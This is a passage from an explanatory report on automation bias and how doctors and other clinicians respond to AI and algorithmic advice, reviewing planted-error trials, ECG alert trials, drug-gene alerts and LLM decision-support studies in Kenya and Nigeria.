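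Three doctors who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the participants' diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

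These averages understate the effect of each error, because half of the cases in the second group had no planted error. If the doctors in that group did as well as the others on those three cases, they averaged about 62% on the three with errors, a drop of 23 points. Doctors evidently still followed some wrong advice despite their training, but because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The team has since tested a warning cue in a larger trial, described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

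### Bad automation or just bad advice

The trial's public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would lower doctors' scores, so the trial may have shown only that bad advice harms diagnosis.

Qazi and colleagues compared wrong AI advice with correct AI advice, so their study can't show that automation makes things worse. That would have required another group that received the same wrong diagnoses, in the same words, from a human colleague. If scores fell equally in both groups, the problem would be advice in general. A group with no advice would also have shown how many of these errors doctors make without it.

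Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts wrote all eight, but half of the doctors read that the advice came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered the doctors' accuracy under both labels, and the difference between the labels could be due to chance.

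This supports Zwaan and her colleagues, but less firmly than it might seem. The published regression results imply that wrong advice, compared with right advice, cut radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of about 11 when the advice was labelled as coming from AI and 8 when it was labelled as coming from a human. For the other doctors, the factors were about 7 and 4. An AI label could therefore make wrong advice moderately more harmful without a study of this size detecting the difference.

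Some evidence also suggests that clinicians give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, asked 283 palliative care professionals to estimate whether patients with advanced cancer would survive two weeks. Participants then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The weight of advice is how far a person moves toward the advice, as a share of the gap between the advice and their first estimate. Someone who starts at 60%, sees 90% and settles on 75% has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. The average weight was 0.44 when participants thought the estimate came from an algorithm and 0.31 when they thought it came from another clinician, although the estimates were identical.

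Participants may have given the algorithm more weight because those in the algorithm group learned that it had been as accurate as a doctor or nurse in an earlier study, while the others had no such information about their human adviser. Professional rivalry doesn't explain the difference, since doctors thought the human adviser was a nurse, nurses thought it was a doctor, and both gave the algorithm more weight. Bruun and colleagues didn't plant any errors in the advice, so giving the algorithm more weight may have been sensible. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where all the advice was correct, doctors were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from AI.

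Most of the harm in planted-error experiments therefore probably comes from a general tendency to follow advice, though an AI label may add to it. Knowing which was responsible would not help Peter. But software differs from a colleague in timing and scale. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, whereas software can offer its view before they have formed their own. The QRISK2 fault also affected more than a quarter of a million patients, far more than the few a colleague's mistake would affect.

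### When the AI is wrong about who benefits

In Peter's situation, software predicts who will benefit from a treatment. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) came closer to this than the experiments on X-rays and diagnoses. Its two experiments involved 223 doctors, recruited through an online survey platform, and used an invented disease and drug. An AI had supposedly labelled each patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug, but patients in both groups responded identically.

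Each doctor saw 60 patients one at a time, 30 with each label, and decided whether to give the drug. The screen then immediately showed whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

| | Experiment 1: the drug works | Experiment 2: the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 105 | 118 |
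| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the labels led doctors to withhold a useful drug. The average doctor left about 13 of every 30 patients labelled "lowly sensitive" untreated, so between six and seven fewer patients recovered. Among the 30 labelled "highly sensitive", withholding the drug meant that between one and two fewer recovered.

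Many doctors may have judged the drug by the patients they treated and ignored the rest. For "highly sensitive" patients, the doctors gave the drug almost the same rating in both experiments, although it worked in one and did nothing in the other. Both ratings are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. In the second experiment, the average doctor left about 26 patients untreated and saw around 18 of them recover anyway, which should have been a strong hint that the drug did nothing.

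Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the labels may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, their training had taught them to follow established classifications, and they had no reason to think the AI was experimental. Each doctor also saw only fairly weak evidence against the labels. In the first experiment, a typical doctor treated 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, the recovery rates would differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance alone. The doctors also gave high ratings to a drug that did nothing, which is harder to excuse.

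The experiments can't settle the dispute about automation, because every participant saw AI labels. Members of the public showed the same pattern in an earlier version of the study, which didn't explicitly present the labels as coming from an AI. This again suggests people trust labels in general.

A polygenic score can put patients into similar groups. In the analysis of four statin trials described earlier, the drugs seemed to work much better in people at high genetic risk, so a co-pilot might one day label Peter "likely to benefit". If the label were wrong, his doctor would be far less likely to find out than the doctors in these experiments, who learned the outcome of every decision within seconds.

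### Experience, time pressure and confidence

Automation bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A clinic has little control over the task, but it can choose who reviews the advice and how much time they have to do it.

Experience seems to help doctors resist wrong advice, though not reliably. In the mammography experiment, wrong advice reduced accuracy by 60 points among inexperienced radiologists and 37 among very experienced ones. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also reports that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But Bruun and colleagues found that clinicians with at least 15 years of experience weighted advice about as heavily as the others did, and *AISIM* found no clear difference between GPs and specialists.

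Computer advice can also harm skilled readers more than less skilled ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study of older mammography software. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. A good reader gains little from correct prompts and can still be misled by wrong ones. Experience presumably helps most when a doctor can see the mistake. A GP with 30 years in practice may spot an implausible blood pressure, but she has never had a way to check a polygenic score.

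A short test is also too little evidence for sorting doctors into the gullible and the sceptical. In the chest X-ray study, 28% of radiologists got both cases with wrong advice wrong, and 28% got both right. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error on each case, about 25% would fall into each group by luck.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on time pressure. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI's errors were real, not planted by the researchers. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that a certain genetic test requires.

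In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. The AI was right in many of the 560, so experts made this switch in more than 7% of the cases where it was wrong. The number of switches was the same with a countdown (19 of 280) as without one (19 of 280). Rosbach and colleagues report that the mistakes were larger under time pressure, with an average error of 28 percentage points rather than 19, but with only 19 mistakes in each condition this could easily be chance. The evidence is firmer that experts relied on the AI more under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

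In this experiment, the AI also brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. But when they followed its advice and moved an estimate across the 25% line, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. A co-pilot could likewise make doctors' estimates of heart risk more accurate on average and still lead them to place some patients on the wrong side of the 3% threshold for a statin.

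Experts who were confident before they saw the AI's estimate relied on it slightly less, while those who were confident afterwards relied on it more. The table shows the main associations from the pathology study on a common scale of 0 to 1.

| Factor | Change in reliance on the AI |
|---|---|
| Ten-second limit | +0.06 |
| One step up in experience (for example, from 5–10 years to 10–15) | −0.06 |
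| One point more confidence, out of five, before seeing the AI | −0.03 |
| One point more confidence, out of five, with the AI | +0.08 |

The researchers controlled only the time limit, so the other rows may reflect something else about the experts. Relying on the AI may also have made the experts confident, rather than their confidence leading them to rely on it. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study of GPs who assessed skin lesions, wrong advice reduced correct diagnoses by 24 points and correct management plans by 29, while the GPs' confidence rose by 5.7 points. Doctors in the chest X-ray study, by contrast, were less confident when their diagnosis was wrong. So a doctor's confidence after reading the advice is a poor sign that she has checked it.

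Asking doctors whether they trust AI is also not enough to show whether they follow wrong advice. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study rated advice as worse when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label made no clear difference to their accuracy. In the first invented-drug experiment, neither doctors' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this particular AI was predicted how often they gave the drug.

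### How little of this concerns prevention

Almost all of these experiments concern people who are already ill. The studies most relevant to a preventive co-pilot are those in which GPs receive estimates of cancer risk. As *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* explains, British GPs' software includes calculators such as QCancer, which estimates the probability of cancer from a patient's symptoms, risk factors and demographics. The GP then decides whether to refer the patient, much as Peter's doctor decides whether to prescribe.

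GPs respond to cancer-risk advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which they gave it an average weight of 0.54. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* reports that GPs liked the algorithm more when they were told how it was developed and how accurate it was, but there was no sign that this information made them more willing to change their decisions. In Britain, a 3% risk of cancer is supposed to justify an urgent referral, and *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* set out to test whether an algorithm brings GPs' referrals closer to that threshold.

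These studies measure how much advice influences a GP, not whether she notices that it is wrong. They also concern cancer that a patient may have now, so a scan or biopsy can soon show whether the GP or the advice was right. None of the planted-error experiments described above used a polygenic score or a smartwatch alert.

Researchers could easily design such an experiment by presenting a borderline patient like Peter to four groups of GPs. One group would see a genetic report with the correct risk of about 6%. Another would see a report giving 15%, because the software had multiplied 4% by the odds ratio of 3.7, the mistake described earlier. A third group would see the same 15% in a letter from a cardiologist, and a fourth would get no genetic report. The materials would have to include the patient's percentile and the score's effect size, so that a careful GP could find the mistake. Otherwise,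 researchers would be faulting doctors for accepting a number they couldn't check.

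## Measuring what clinicians do with advice in live care

Following advice in a clinic takes time and money that it doesn't take in an experiment, and researchers have to work out from the records what the clinician did. Few studies measure how clinicians respond to advice in live care. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of predictive tools. Only 24% used the tool prospectively, and 64% reported only technical measures such as accuracy.

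### Genetic reports for 23,840 people

The US research network eMERGE has returned genome-informed risk reports to 23,840 people aged 3 to 75 and placed them in their health records. *Returning integrated genomic risk and clinical recommendations* (Linder and colleagues, 2023) describes how the network produces the reports. Participants give a saliva or blood sample and enter their family history online. One laboratory calculates polygenic scores, another sequences a small set of genes in adults, and software combines the results with family history and data from the health record. The reports cover 11 conditions, including coronary heart disease, type 2 diabetes, breast cancer and, in children, asthma.

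Depending on the condition, patients can be labelled "high risk" because of a disease-causing variant, a high polygenic score or a family history, but not because of high cholesterol or blood pressure alone. The network chose cut-offs at which a high polygenic score was comparable to an established risk factor, such as family history, or at least doubled the odds of disease. The cut-off is the top 10% for prostate cancer, the top 5% for coronary heart disease and the top 2% for type 2 diabetes. Peter, at the 95th percentile for heart disease, would only just qualify.

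Hingorani objects that the diabetes cut-off misses 94% of cases, and that the reports give an absolute risk only for breast cancer and coronary heart disease. A doctor who reads that a patient has a high risk of atrial fibrillation therefore can't compare that risk with a treatment threshold. No guideline told doctors what to do about a high polygenic score either, so the network spent eight months adapting existing advice for risks of similar size. A doctor who disregards that advice isn't necessarily making a mistake.

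According to *Return of genome-informed risk-assessment results for common conditions* (2026), 8,305 participants (35%) were at high risk of at least one condition, and 76% of those were at high risk of only one. About 3,400 were at high risk based on family history alone, which a doctor could have learned by asking. Staff tried to explain the results individually to the other 4,911 by phone, by video or in person. They succeeded with 78.5% of the adults and 67.5% of the children, and most of the failures were because they couldn't reach people.

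That paper covers the delivery of the reports but not the orders, referrals or treatments that followed, which eMERGE plans to measure. Wagholikar, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Current Limitations of Electronic Health Record Systems in Supporting Pragmatic Clinical Trials*, explain why this is hard. Of the 98 outcomes the network wanted to extract from health records, 54 depended on clinicians' orders. Record systems store a new order as free text or in a vendor's own code, and add a standard code only once the order has been carried out. If Peter's doctor ordered a calcium scan and he never went, a search for standard codes would find nothing, and the doctor would appear to have ignored the report. The network decided to match the text of the orders to the outcomes by hand.

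The orders alone won't show whether a report changed care. eMERGE intends to check whether high-risk patients receive more preventive care than the others, but people with a strong family history would probably get more of it without any report. It would be fairer to compare people just above and just below the cut-off for a high polygenic score. Someone at the 94th percentile for heart disease has nearly the same genetic risk as someone at the 96th, but only the second is labelled high-risk on the score.

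### Doctors' plans after a heart disease score

Ntritsos, Ornan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of polygenic risk score (PRS) for coronary artery disease*, gave three US doctors a risk profile for each of 150 patients and asked what the doctors changed. Each profile combined a polygenic score with clinical data. The patients were aged 18 to 55, with an LDL of 130 mg/dL or less and no diabetes or heart disease. The doctors said the score had influenced their decisions for 100 of the patients.

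In 73 of the 100 cases, the doctor used the score to educate the patient, and in five to reassure the patient that the current treatment was right. Six patients received lifestyle advice and six closer monitoring. Four received a recommendation to start a statin, two discussed a stronger one, and one went for a heart scan. The remaining three responses fell under "other". The paper counts 96 of the 100 cases as changes in management, which is generous because it includes the 73 cases of patient education and the five in which treatment stayed the same.

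The study had no control group, the doctors were interested in genetics and reported on their own behaviour, and some of the authors work for OpenDNA, which makes the software. The patients also had little reason to take a statin, since they averaged 42 years old with an LDL of 106. In MI-GENES, the randomized trial described earlier, participants were older and at moderate risk, and learning their genetic risk led more of them to start a statin. A score probably changes prescribing most when the doctor and patient are already considering the drug.

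### What happens after an electrocardiogram alert

Trials of ECG software provide better evidence because they compare clinicians who receive alerts with clinicians who don't. EAGLE, a US primary care trial, tested software that screens ECGs for a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. The condition is treatable but often causes no symptoms at first. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports results for 358 clinicians and 22,641 adults without known heart failure. The software flagged 6% of patients and advised the clinician to consider an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

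Three Taiwanese trials tested similar alerts in hospitals. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes an alert for the same condition, tested in 13,631 inpatients. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECGs for Atrial Fibrillation Identification and Enhanced Oral Anticoagulant Adoption* (2025) describes an alert for atrial fibrillation, which doctors treat with anticoagulants to prevent strokes. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a warning that the patient was at high risk of death. The table compares flagged patients whose clinicians saw the alert with those whose clinicians didn't.

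| Trial | What clinicians did | What happened to flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| EAGLE: low ejection fraction, US primary care | Echocardiogram for 49.6% with the alert, 38.1% without | New diagnosis in 19.5% with the alert, 14.5% without |
| Low ejection fraction, Taiwanese inpatients | More cardiology consultations | New diagnosis in 13.0% with the alert, 8.9% without |
| Atrial fibrillation, Taiwanese hospitals | Anticoagulant for 23.3% with the alert, 12.0% without | No significant difference in strokes or deaths |
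| Risk of death, Taiwanese hospitals | More intensive care | Death rate 31% lower with the alert |

In EAGLE, half of the flagged patients didn't get the scan. Some didn't need one, but the extra scans prompted by the alert suggest that others did. If every diagnosis came from a scan, about 39% of scans in flagged patients found the condition when clinicians saw the alert, and 38% when they didn't. The extra scans were therefore about as likely to find the condition as those clinicians would have ordered anyway, which means that clinicians without the alert were missing some patients who had it.

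A preventive co-pilot could also make clinicians less careful with patients it doesn't flag. EAGLE's results are somewhat reassuring, since the published percentages imply that about 17% of unflagged patients in each group had an echocardiogram. But EAGLE was a weak test of this danger, because the software emailed clinicians only about positive results, and they had to open the patient's record to see a negative one.

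Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, asked 29 of the EAGLE clinicians about their experience. Several had received alerts about patients with known heart disease, and one about a patient with end-stage liver disease. "After the first couple of doing that, I started almost disregarding," one clinician said. The alerts came by email, outside the health record and often between appointments, so acting on one could mean an unplanned half-hour phone call. Some alerts concerned ECGs that another department had ordered, and the primary care clinician didn't know whose job it was to respond. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* notes that clinicians who took no action received weekly reminders, and Barry and colleagues found that these reminders irritated them.

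The teams that had followed the advice most often raised much the same complaints as those that had followed it least, so the complaints alone don't explain who acted on the advice. Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool* reports that clinicians varied widely, and that those who followed the software's advice most often were twice as likely to diagnose a low ejection fraction as those who followed it least. The high adopters also tended to have less experience with complex patients. Whether a patient benefits from an alert can therefore depend on which clinician receives it.

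*Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither trial of low ejection fraction was designed to show that patients end up healthier. The atrial fibrillation trial counted strokes and deaths, but it was too small to expect a difference. The alert led to about 31 extra anticoagulant prescriptions among 275 flagged patients. If 4% of those 31 would otherwise have had a stroke within a year, even a perfect drug would have prevented only about one stroke. More than three-quarters of flagged patients left without the recommended type of anticoagulant, although a doctor can usually confirm atrial fibrillation from the ECG itself.

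### The trial that lowered mortality

Lin and colleagues tested their warning in 15,965 emergency and hospital patients treated by 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The true relative reduction in the death rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 30%. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, found no other randomized trial that reported lower mortality as its main outcome.

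The warning predicted death without identifying a disease, so it gave doctors a reason to examine patients more closely but no particular treatment to approve. Flagged patients received more intensive care, but Lin and colleagues say they don't know exactly how the alert reduced deaths. Among flagged patients, cardiac deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, or from roughly 19 deaths to 2. This drop looks implausibly large, because it exceeds what most heart drugs achieve.

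The design may also have exaggerated the benefit. The trial randomized patients rather than doctors, so the same doctors treated both groups. If an alert moved one patient up the queue for an intensive care bed, a patient in the control group may have waited longer. Many of the trial's authors could profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals. The trial is good evidence that an alert can change care enough to save lives on a hospital ward, but it is poor evidence about healthy people like Peter, whose doctor has no urgent problem to look for.

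### Drug-gene alerts

To prevent harm from a drug, a genetic alert can warn a doctor who orders a painkiller such as ibuprofen for a patient whose genes make them clear it unusually slowly. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 such alerts at Sanford Health, a US hospital group, between 2020 and 2024. Clinicians initially accepted 62.6% of them, and 96.1% when the patient had never taken this kind of painkiller.

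The difference is partly sensible, since a patient's years of taking ibuprofen without trouble are relevant to the doctor's decision. But they don't guarantee safety, because a stomach bleed can come without warning. Accepting the advice can also have bad results. In 43% of cases the clinician cancelled the drug without ordering another, and in 15% the clinician switched to a different type of painkiller, such as an opioid. An audit that counted both as successes could reward a clinic for leaving people in pain or exposing them to a riskier drug.

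Acceptance was much lower in *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology*, a study of cancer patients. Clinicians accepted 31% of 26 alerts and dismissed 42%, leaving the original order in place. They spent a median of seven seconds on each alert, which is hardly long enough to weigh a genetic result against a patient's history.

Doctors override ordinary alerts about drug interactions even more often. In one hospital, they overrode 6,551 of 7,098 (92%), according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In a third of the overrides they said they would monitor the patient for the interaction, in about a quarter they said the patient had already tolerated the combination, and in 13% they gave no reason. Both reasons can be good, but choosing "will monitor" from a menu doesn't prove that anyone monitored the patient.

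The number of alerts probably explains part of the gap between 92% and Sanford's 37%. The hospital's doctors saw an interaction alert for about one order in 13, while Sanford's painkiller alerts appeared about 42 times a month across the whole group.

### One thousand red alerts in Kenya

The most detailed record of clinicians' responses comes from Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and aren't physicians. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. The tool was based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. As an officer typed up a visit, AI Consult checked the notes and showed a green light for no problems, yellow for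 minor ones or red for critical ones, but the officer could ignore it.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned referral to hospital, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was 45% lower to 8% higher.

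The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 24 control patients and 329 whose officer had the tool, while another contributed 585 control patients and 90 whose officer had the tool. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw percentages are misleading. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave the company computing credits and technical help.

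The tool improved the officers' notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans they recorded, but made no clear difference to prevention. Officers diagnosed new hypertension in 4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. Among patients they identified as at risk of type 2 diabetes, they tested 5.1% with the tool and 5.8% without it. The trial excluded check-ups, and most patients had come in with an infection, so officers may have left diabetes screening for another visit.

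Six family physicians formed a panel to assess the clinical outcomes, which included a review of 1,000 red alerts.

| Question | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|
| Was the tool's advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 49.4%, mostly 42.4%, neutral 4.0%, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 3.1%, unsafe and inappropriate 1.1% |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 19.5%, partly 57.3%, not at all 23.2% |
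| Was the officer's response justified? | Yes 28.4%, no 71.6% |

Under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance. The experts considered 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, so officers could have followed bad advice at most 42 times. The experts approved 918 pieces, and officers fully followed at most 195 of them, so there were at least 723 cases where officers didn't fully follow good advice.

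Officers ignored 232 alerts completely, so most of the 716 unjustified responses weren't outright refusals. They followed another 195 alerts completely, which means at least 289 of the unjustified responses were partial. An officer might, for example, order the test that the tool suggested but keep an antibiotic that it had warned against. A log that recorded only "accepted" or "rejected" wouldn't show these partial responses.

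The 71.6% also applies only to visits where the tool had found a serious problem in the notes, so it is weak evidence about the officers' decisions in general. The experts were reading records, which may have made the advice look better than it was.

### A different picture from Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) checked AI advice against the judgment of doctors who had examined the same patients. At two clinics in Kano, 21 community health workers, who are not physicians, drafted care plans for 660 patient visits. They then received comments from a language model and could revise their plans. A physician saw each patient separately and provided the treatment, so the AI's advice never affected anyone's care. The physician later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

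The health workers said the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed prescriptions in 54%. The physicians who reviewed the plans saw almost no improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions reduced that share by 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The advice slightly reduced the number of missing drugs but increased the number of tests the physicians considered useless.

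The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third. Its suggestions on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's decisions as towards them, and the health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that helped. A high overall rejection rate therefore doesn't show that health workers are filtering out bad advice, so a buyer should ask for separate rejection rates for good and bad suggestions.

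Academic physicians also reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients, chosen because the first physician had rated the original plan as harmful or the revision as a big change. They judged that the advice cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met those same patients found a reduction of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Penda's experts also worked from records, so they may have been too generous to the AI and too hard on the clinical officers.

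The disagreement mattered most for patients with uncontrolled hypertension, where the academics saw more value in the extra treatment the AI proposed. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or that the physicians on site may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to benefit from more aggressive treatment. Both explanations are plausible, and short-term follow-up couldn't distinguish between them.

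### Why clinics and experiments point in opposite directions

Doctors in planted-error experiments often follow wrong advice, while the clinicians at Penda mostly failed to follow good advice. Much of this contrast comes from how often the software is wrong. Suppose doctors accept 60% of suggestions, whether right or wrong. In an experiment where half of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, they accept 300 wrong ones and reject 200 right ones. In a clinic where 4% of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, they accept 24 wrong ones and reject 384 right ones. The experiment seems to show over-reliance and the clinic under-reliance, even though the doctors behave the same way in both. As models improve, rejected good advice will make up a larger share of the mistakes in clinics, unless doctors begin to accept more of the advice. These counts don't measure harm, and one dangerous prescription can do more harm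 than many skipped tests.

Following advice also takes more effort in live care than in an experiment. A participant in an experiment can adopt the AI's diagnosis by typing it into a box. An EAGLE clinician who agreed with an alert had to call the patient, explain why the AI had flagged possible heart failure, order a scan and deal with the result, whereas ignoring the email took no work. Clinicians told Barry and colleagues that a scan could cost several thousand dollars, and that extra orders might delay scans for patients who needed them more urgently. A drug alert, unlike an email, interrupts an order, but overriding it is still often quicker than finding another drug.

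Patients can also refuse treatment. If Peter turns down a statin his doctor recommends, the record may show only that the software made a suggestion and nobody prescribed anything. Wagholikar and colleagues note that patients may also disagree with the clinician or go elsewhere for follow-up. A low treatment rate can therefore reflect patients' choices as much as clinicians' neglect, and researchers need the clinician's orders and notes to distinguish the two.

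Distrust is one reason clinicians don't follow AI advice, though perhaps a smaller one than critics of doctors assume. Some EAGLE clinicians wanted to examine the patient themselves, and others worried that the developers had trained the software on people unlike their own patients. In Nigeria, however, 17 of 19 health workers said they trusted the AI's advice, but the group followed only a third of it.

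Clinicians also often don't know what to do with genetic advice. Clark, Wallingford and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing healthcare providers to use polygenic risk scores*, interviewed 30 genetics professionals who had worked with the scores, and many saw the lack of guidelines as a main barrier to using them. *GP perspectives on genomics in primary care* cites a survey of Australian clinicians with fairly good knowledge of genomics, in which 44% felt "not at all prepared" to use polygenic scores. A doctor may file an eMERGE report without acting on it because there is no agreed next step.

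Doctors may still over-rely on a preventive co-pilot. The clinicians in these trials had to do extra work to follow the advice, whereas a co-pilot that prepares Peter's prescription for one-click approval makes it easier to agree than to disagree. The high override rates in this section may therefore be a poor guide to what his doctor will do.

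## Designing the doctor's review

A co-pilot's developers affect how much work it takes a doctor to disagree with it by choosing when the advice appears, what information comes with it and what she has to do to approve it. Researchers have tested most of these choices in experiments involving skin lesions, breathing problems and sepsis, rather than a healthy person's ten-year risk.

### Who goes first

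Orson Xu and colleagues tested an AI dermatology tool on nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, and published the results in Nature Medicine in August 2026. People who saw the AI's answer before judging the image themselves were more likely to defer to it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's university, reports that this was true of both doctors and laypeople, and that a written explanation shown first had an especially strong effect on doctors. The finding is a good reason to ask for the doctor's view first, but the account gives no figure or confidence interval for the effect, so a buyer can't use it to estimate how many errors that would prevent.

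A smaller trial suggests the opposite. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave written cases to 70 US doctors and to a customised version of GPT-4. Of the doctors, 27 read the AI's assessment before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then read the AI's assessment and could revise their answers. Both groups also saw a table that listed every proposed diagnosis, marked whether it came from the doctor, the AI or both, and summarised the evidence for and against it.

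Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's assessment averaged 75% at first and 82% after seeing it, a gain of 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6). Those who saw the AI's assessment first averaged 85%. The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6 points). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

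The two studies are compatible. In the second trial, the AI alone averaged 87% against the doctors' 75%, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice. Deferring to software that is usually better than the doctor will raise her average score, but it is dangerous in the minority of cases where the software is wrong. Among the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's assessment, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

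For preventive care, it is still better for the doctor to give her own answer before seeing the software's advice. Peter's decision isn't urgent, and cases in the trial took only about a minute longer that way, a difference that could be due to chance. Her first answer is also the only record of what she would have done without the software.

The doctor's answer can influence the AI too. Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases in which the AI went first and 29 in which it had already received the doctor's answer. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of the first group and 48% of the second. Agreement influenced by the doctor's answer is worth little as a second opinion, so a co-pilot that uses a language model should finish its own assessment before it receives the doctor's.

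### Explanations that persuade

The Nature Medicine study also compared a prediction alone with several kinds of explanation, including a paragraph written by a language model. Among laypeople, the written explanation improved accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and reduced it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). A wrong prediction without an explanation reduced accuracy by only 14.6%. The explanations made people trust the AI more without helping them judge whether it was right. Laypeople also found vague explanations more convincing, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

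Doctors were much harder to mislead than laypeople, and their accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, a better result than in most of the planted-error experiments described earlier. AI assistance improved their accuracy by 25.8% without an explanation and 17.7% with a written one. Zewe describes clinicians as performing best with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing doctors with laypeople is also imperfect, because the laypeople only had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, while the doctors had to list the possible skin diseases. The explanations did make doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

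Explanations can also make specialists slightly more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% (77.0 to 82.6) with the software's predictions alone and 82.7% (80.3 to 85.0) with predictions and explanations. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. A dermatologist can check whether the lesion has the feature named in the explanation.

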